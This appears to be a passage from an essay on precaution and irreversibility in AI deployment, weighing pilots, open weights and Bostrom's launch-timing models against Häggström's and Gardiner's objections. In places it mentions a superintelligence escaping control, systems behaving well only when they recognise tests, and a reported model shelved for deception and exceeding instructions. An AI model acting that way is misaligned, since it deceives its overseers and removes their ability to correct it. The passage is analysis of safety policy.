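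An industry may settle on one design too early. Gans cites research on nuclear power, where military needs shaped the early choice of reactor and safer or more efficient designs may have lost out. If AI developers all pursue one approach and it proves harmful, a regulator may have nothing better to switch to. He therefore recommends public funding for alternatives that the market neglects.

The clearest case of irreversible deployment is releasing a model's weights, the numbers set during training that are needed to run it. Once a developer publishes them, people can copy them and run the model on their own computers. The developer can't recall the copies or make anyone install a correction. Waymo, by contrast, updated every car affected by its school-bus fault in under two weeks. Publishing the weights lets outside researchers study the model, which may reveal problems sooner. But a developer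 can get some of that benefit by first letting researchers use the model on its own servers, where it can still cut off access.

It is often worth spending money to keep the option of withdrawing an AI system. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes a precautionary principle for irreversible harm as paying a premium to stay flexible while new information arrives. In the running example, being able to withdraw a fully deployed system after one year saves 17 lives over ten years, compared with the pilot. A health service should therefore be willing to spend money on keeping its radiologists in practice, unless the same money could save more than 17 lives elsewhere. It may still need the option to withdraw after a good first year, because later software updates can introduce new faults.

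### Deaths during a delay

Supporters of early deployment can reply that nothing is more irreversible than a death. The people who die while a regulator runs a pilot won't benefit from what she learns.

This is true, and the ten-year totals count those deaths in full. But deaths are permanent under every plan, so their permanence alone doesn't favour any of them. The plans differ in whether the regulator can choose again. If she waits a year for a conclusive study, the delay causes 19 additional deaths on average, but she can deploy the system afterwards. If she deploys it irreversibly, it has a 30 per cent chance of killing 30 more people than the status quo in each of the following nine years, and she will know this and be unable to stop it. Allowing for that probability, those later deaths average 81, more than the 19 caused by waiting, so waiting is better.

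The case for waiting is weaker if the commitment is short. If a better system would replace this one within about three years anyway, waiting would prevent too few later deaths to justify even a one-year delay. Waiting is also not worthwhile if the study would take too long.

Waiting can also have effects that are hard to reverse. The OECD chapter makes this point about climate change, where a government can't recover the money it spends on cutting emissions, but also can't undo the warming that occurs if it waits. Treich's example is the ozone layer, where keeping the status quo did lasting damage. Scientists knew by 1974 that chlorine could destroy ozone at high altitude, but governments didn't agree on the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals responsible, until 1987.

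A delay could also prevent a good AI system from ever being deployed if its developer ran out of money or a temporary ban became permanent. In the running example, starting with a pilot loses its advantage even over irreversible deployment if it creates a risk greater than about one in four that a good system never goes into general use. A regulator can reduce this risk by announcing before the pilot which results will lead to approval, so that developers and investors know what they are waiting for.

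## AI failures from which there is no recovery

A pilot deployment is useful because people can learn from its failures. When a robotaxi drives into a construction site, engineers can study the mistake and change the software. After an irrecoverable failure, nobody is left to do that. The usual example is a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at almost everything, that escapes human control and kills everyone.

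### When the first failure may be the last

Most dangerous technologies, including airbags, became safer because people learned from small-scale failures first. This approach doesn't work if a single failure can kill everyone, because nobody would be left to try again.

A clean record is also weak evidence about a danger of this kind, because anyone alive to examine the record will find no human extinction in it, however large the risk is. The zero-failure formula used for driverless cars depends on many separate trials. Showing that a launch has less than a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone would take about 300 comparable launches without a disaster, and there may be only one launch that matters.

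Staged deployment also gives less protection. A system that can copy itself onto other computers and act on its own may endanger everyone, even if it has only a few customers. Splitting the population between two options, as Manski suggests, doesn't help when a failure of one option also kills the people assigned to the other.

Developers can still get useful but indirect evidence from weaker systems, simulations and near misses. A system too weak to escape human control can't show what a stronger one would do, and a stronger one might behave well in tests only because it could tell they were tests. Waiting has a high option value when a failure would be permanent, but only if researchers can learn something important before the launch.

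### Adding a risk to everyone

In the running example, deploying the new system for ten years saves 190 lives on average. Suppose it also has a small chance, *q*, of killing all eight billion people alive. The expected losses cancel the expected gains when

*q* × 8,000,000,000 = 190,

which makes *q* about 1 in 42 million. No test could show that a risk is that small, since the zero-failure formula would require about 126 million launches without a disaster.

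A regulator who worried about every imaginable route to extinction could never approve anything. She couldn't safely reject anything either, because someone could just as easily imagine the system preventing an extinction. For robotaxis and mammogram software, it makes more sense to consider only realistic routes, and there don't seem to be any. Advanced AI is a harder case because some experts think the danger is real.

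The calculation also changes if the benefit is vast. The 170,000 deaths each day add up to 62 million a year. A system that prevented all those deaths for ten years would save about 620 million lives, which would raise the break-even risk from 1 in 42 million to about 1 in 13.

### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom values such a system in years of life. Counting deaths is a crude measure, because everyone alive today will eventually die without the system. The average person alive now can expect to live about 40 more years. He supposes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years.

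If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

so *x* can be as high as 97 per cent. If the system would extend people's remaining lives by only 20 years, from 40 to 60, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. It rises further if life after the launch would also be better:

| Quality of life after the launch | Break-even risk with 1,400 years to live | Break-even risk with 60 years to live |
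|---|---|---|
| The same as now | 97% | 33% |
| Twice as good | 99% | 67% |

These figures are the highest risks at which launching is better than *never* launching, so they don't show that anyone should launch at a risk of 97 per cent when waiting might reduce it. They also depend on valuing every extra year equally. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die at once, even with a small bonus for playing.

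The average also depends on everyone getting the treatment. If only a quarter of people got it, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 380 years and the break-even risk would still be 89 per cent. But the other three quarters would face the risk of death and gain nothing.

### How long to wait for a safer system

Waiting lets researchers make the system safer, but people may die in the meantime. Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom cites, turns this trade-off into a simple rule. Let *p* be the current chance that a launch would end in disaster, *s* the proportion by which safety work reduces that chance each year, and *m* the background hazard, which is the yearly chance of dying from something else before the launch.

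Waiting for a short time has two effects, which can be expressed as yearly rates:

- The chance of disaster at launch falls by *sp*.
- The background hazard may strike first. This wastes a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − *p*, so the loss is *m*(1 − *p*).

Waiting is worthwhile as long as *sp* is larger than *m*(1 − *p*). The two are equal when

*p* = *m* / (*m* + *s*),

and that is the level of risk at which to launch.

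Suppose the risk of disaster is 20 per cent today and safety work reduces it by 10 per cent a year. The answer then depends on whose survival *m* describes. An average person with 40 years left has a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 40, or 2.5 per cent. For humanity, the relevant risk is extinction from another cause, such as nuclear war or an engineered disease. Nobody knows how likely that is, but suppose it is 0.1 per cent a year.

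| | An average person alive today | Humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly background hazard | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Risk at which to launch | 20% | 1% |
| Delay | None | About 30 years |
| Chance of a good outcome if the launch is now | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of a good outcome if the launch is in 30 years | 47% | 96% |

Both columns use the same estimates of how dangerous the system is and how fast it is becoming safer. Someone who cares only about people alive today should launch immediately, because more than half of them would die during a 30-year wait. But waiting cuts the total chance of extinction from 20 per cent to about 4 per cent, so someone who cares only about whether humanity survives should wait. They disagree about whose survival matters, and better safety research wouldn't settle that.

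People alive today also have different interests. Someone with a 10 per cent chance of dying each year, which is typical around age 85, would do best to accept a launch risk of up to 50 per cent.

Competition between developers also raises *m*. Suppose a company thinks there is a 5 per cent chance each year that a rival will launch a system that kills everyone. Even if the company cares only about humanity's survival, its launch threshold rises to about a third, so it should launch today if the risk is 20 per cent. If all developers could agree to wait and trusted each other to do so, then by the same reasoning, they should wait 30 years. An enforceable agreement could therefore be worth more than several years of safety research.

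Safety research may also bring the launch forward instead of making it safer. Suppose a government uses an *m* of 1 per cent and so will launch when the risk falls to about 9 per cent. If a new technique cuts the risk from 12 per cent to 9, the government will launch almost three years earlier, at practically the same risk.

### Safety progress, discounting and quality of life

Bostrom uses a slightly fuller version of the rule. It allows for the small risk of death that remains after a successful launch, and lowers the launch threshold to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*). Here *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after the launch, and *r* is the continuous rate of safety progress. With 40 and 1,400 years to live, his formula gives these delays in years:

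| Yearly reduction in risk | Starting risk of 20% | Starting risk of 50% | Starting risk of 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 31.4 |
| 5% | None | 8.8 | 21.3 |
| 20% | 3.2 | 7.3 | 10.2 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

Unless the starting risk is extremely high, the best delay is longest when safety progress is moderate. Very fast progress soon makes the system safe enough to deploy, while waiting through very slow progress reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime.

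Bostrom then adds several features of how people value their lives. A starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by 5 per cent a year shows the effect of each:

| Assumptions | Delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8.8 years | 32% |
| Later years count for less, by 3% a year | 15.3 years | 23% |
| The same discount, but life after the launch is twice as good | 5.7 years | 37% |
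| The same again, but each extra year adds less value than the one before | About 9 years | 31% |

Discounting favours waiting in this example because most of the benefit is centuries away, while death in a failed launch would be immediate. A better quality of life after the launch favours launching sooner, because each year of delay is another year without it. If life were ten times as good, the delay would shrink to about five months. The last row uses a mild form of risk aversion that Bostrom takes from research on how people value their health.

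None of these adjustments brings the launch risk anywhere near 1 per cent, because they all count only the interests of people already alive.

### Fast development followed by a pause

The pace of safety research will probably vary. Bostrom expects moderate progress until developers have a system capable enough to launch. Once they have one, researchers can study the system itself and use it in their work. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, and then diminishing returns.

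A delay is therefore most valuable just after the system is built, and in his models a pause of months or a few years at that point is often best. In many of them, reaching that stage sooner is also better, because the best safety research can't begin until then.

During the pause, testing can help decide when to launch. In one model, Bostrom assumes that the initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven figures from 1 to 99 per cent, and that a system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. Such tests quickly expose a terrible system but can easily miss a fairly dangerous one. A system with a constant risk of 10 per cent would pass five tests 59 per cent of the time, and one with a risk of 20 per cent would pass 33 per cent of the time. The best plan is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it fails, rather than set a date in advance.

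He also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might be less willing to pause later, when it would help more. Work might move to less careful developers or to the military. Computer hardware might keep improving during the pause, making progress dangerously fast once it ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent. He is more comfortable with a leading company using its head start to pause, because that pause would end when a rival caught up. But the rival may catch up before the system is safe.

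The plan depends on developers being able to keep a finished system under control while they study it. If the system could escape during testing, the danger would begin before the official launch, and starting tests sooner would bring it forward. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reflects this concern. It describes containing models in isolated computing environments during research, monitoring them closely when the company's own staff use them, and adding safeguards for public release.

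On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had already built. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company considered the model's level of deception high and that the model was willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) says that researchers raised the concerns during internal testing and that the company had planned to release the model in October. Seven weeks after the announcement, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later model.

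OpenAI let test results stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and Bostrom says that tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing to do that. But this decision was easier than the one in his models. Nobody expected Astra to end disease, so withholding it for a few weeks probably caused little harm. A company that believed its system could prevent 170,000 deaths a day would be under far more pressure to release it. OpenAI also applied its own standard, and a competitor might have set a lower one.

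### Future generations

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves future generations out of the calculation. Bostrom's earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that what happens to people in the far future matters enormously. In the new paper, he deliberately takes a *person-affecting* view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, and leaves the other perspective for later work.

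Even a modest concern for future people greatly changes the best time to launch. With a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by 5 per cent a year, people alive today maximise their life expectancy by launching after about nine years, at a risk of 32 per cent. Their life expectancy is then 774 years. If they gave up a tenth of that for later generations, they could wait about 22 years, when the risk would be 16 per cent. Waiting 45 years would reduce the risk to 5 per cent and still leave them a life expectancy of 460 years.

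Bostrom notes that the risk, as he defines it, could also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. This creates another problem, because a launch with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone would then be no worse than one certain to kill 97 per cent of people, chosen at random, and give the rest very long lives. Almost everyone would reject the second launch, but the first seems even worse to anyone who cares about humanity's future, because the survivors of the second could at least have children and rebuild.

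Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He has told critics that the 97 per cent figure shows only when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable, and that deliberately killing part of the population may differ morally from allowing a technology to go ahead. He has also said he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as the whole of ethics, but he thinks its implications are worth working out.

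Häggström is not satisfied with this defence because he thinks Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, especially when policymakers might act on it. A philosopher can reasonably work through one moral view at a time, but "swift to harbor" sounds like practical advice, and the case for speed comes largely from counting the deaths of people alive today. If only extinction matters, a few years' delay in reaching the capability does much less harm.

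### Preferences and consent

Häggström also complains that the models include how long and how well people live, but not what people want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. People may want their grandchildren to have a future, or want to live in a world they understand.

Bostrom thinks the effects of people's concern for their relatives roughly cancel out, because old people may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake while young people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake. This answers only part of the objection, because many people also care about descendants who haven't been born yet.

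His paper doesn't discuss consent, which Häggström considers a shocking omission. Nobody could opt out of a superintelligence. But Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree first.

A majority vote would make the decision more legitimate, but it wouldn't make it fair to everyone. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. A healthy majority could therefore vote for a delay that many people in these groups wouldn't survive. He adds that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour launching earlier. But young children and future generations can't vote, and an early launch may put much more of their lives at risk.

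The conflict would be less severe if people could get much of the medical benefit without a superintelligence. Bostrom acknowledges that treatments for ageing might come from narrower AI or ordinary research, and that this would make longer delays worthwhile. Under Binder's rule, cutting the yearly risk of death from 2.5 to 1.25 per cent lowers the launch threshold from 20 to 11 per cent and adds about six years of waiting. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such treatments are, though the case for an early launch depends heavily on that likelihood.

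### Probabilities that nobody can check

In these models, the best time to launch depends on the risk of disaster today and how fast it is falling, both of which are guesses that nobody can check before the launch. When the risk falls by 5 per cent a year, the best time to launch is now if the starting risk is 20 per cent, and 21 years from now if it is 95 per cent.

Disagreement about the starting risk is easier to handle than it looks. Someone who thought starting risks of 5 and 95 per cent were equally likely could use the average, 50 per cent, and wait about nine years, as long as they would learn nothing in the meantime. Someone following maxmin would use 95 per cent and wait 21 years.

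Uncertainty about the speed of progress is harder to handle, because the delay doesn't simply rise or fall with it. Researchers may not know whether they are making progress. If they learned to remove the visible signs of deception without removing the deception, the measured risk would fall even though the true risk had not, and a launch that followed the rule would come too early.

The calculation also assumes that death is the worst possible outcome. If a failed launch might instead leave people in permanent servitude to an AI system or to whoever controlled it, the acceptable risk would be lower than in any of these models.

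### Gardiner's conditions for caution

Since the probabilities are so unreliable, it is tempting to ignore them and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Philosophers call this rule *maximin*. It is usually far too cautious, as the running example showed. In his 2006 article *A Core Precautionary Principle*, Stephen Gardiner restricts the rule to cases that meet four conditions, three of which he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls:

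- Decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have outcomes that they find unacceptable.
- The threats are realistic.

An ordinary AI system doesn't meet these conditions. A regulator often has usable estimates for robotaxis, and she can't treat the 40 lives a year that the system in the running example might save as unimportant.

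Launching a superintelligence clearly meets the condition about probabilities, and human extinction is about as unacceptable as an outcome can be. Whether the threat is realistic is more controversial. Hopster observes that scholars of the precautionary principle all seem to agree that it must be, which excludes fantasies. GPT-6.1 Astra deceived people and exceeded its instructions, which shows that developers can build a capable system that behaves in ways they don't want. That is one part of the feared scenario, so the threat would be hard to dismiss as fantasy, although the model's behavior doesn't show that a later one could kill everyone.

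Whether the condition about gains is met again depends on the moral standpoint. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival may not mind much whether the benefits arrive now or in 30 years. But a person who will die within five years without new medicine has a great deal to gain from an early launch, so the condition fails for her and Gardiner's principle gives her no reason to accept a delay.

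Even when all the conditions for using maximin seem to hold, waiting can also end in extinction, through a nuclear war or an engineered disease that a superintelligence might have prevented. If extinction is a realistic possibility either way, launching and waiting have the same worst outcome, and maximin doesn't favour either. Someone then has to judge which is more likely to lead to extinction, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary. A rough comparison may be enough, though. If the launch risk is anywhere between 5 and 50 per cent and the background risk is well below 1 per cent a year, waiting a few years is safer for humanity, provided that safety research is making real progress.

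The same comparison doesn't support waiting forever. If the background risk never fell to zero, humanity would eventually die out while waiting, so even a dangerous launch would offer a better chance of survival than waiting indefinitely.

*There is no core to precaution* rejects Gardiner's aim of capturing precaution in a single rule. It describes several precautionary practices from navigation and argues that together they match people's intuitions better. Developers of advanced AI could similarly combine several precautions, such as isolating a system during tests and agreeing in advance which results would stop its release. Each can reduce the danger without agreement on its probability, but none establishes when the remaining risk is low enough to launch.
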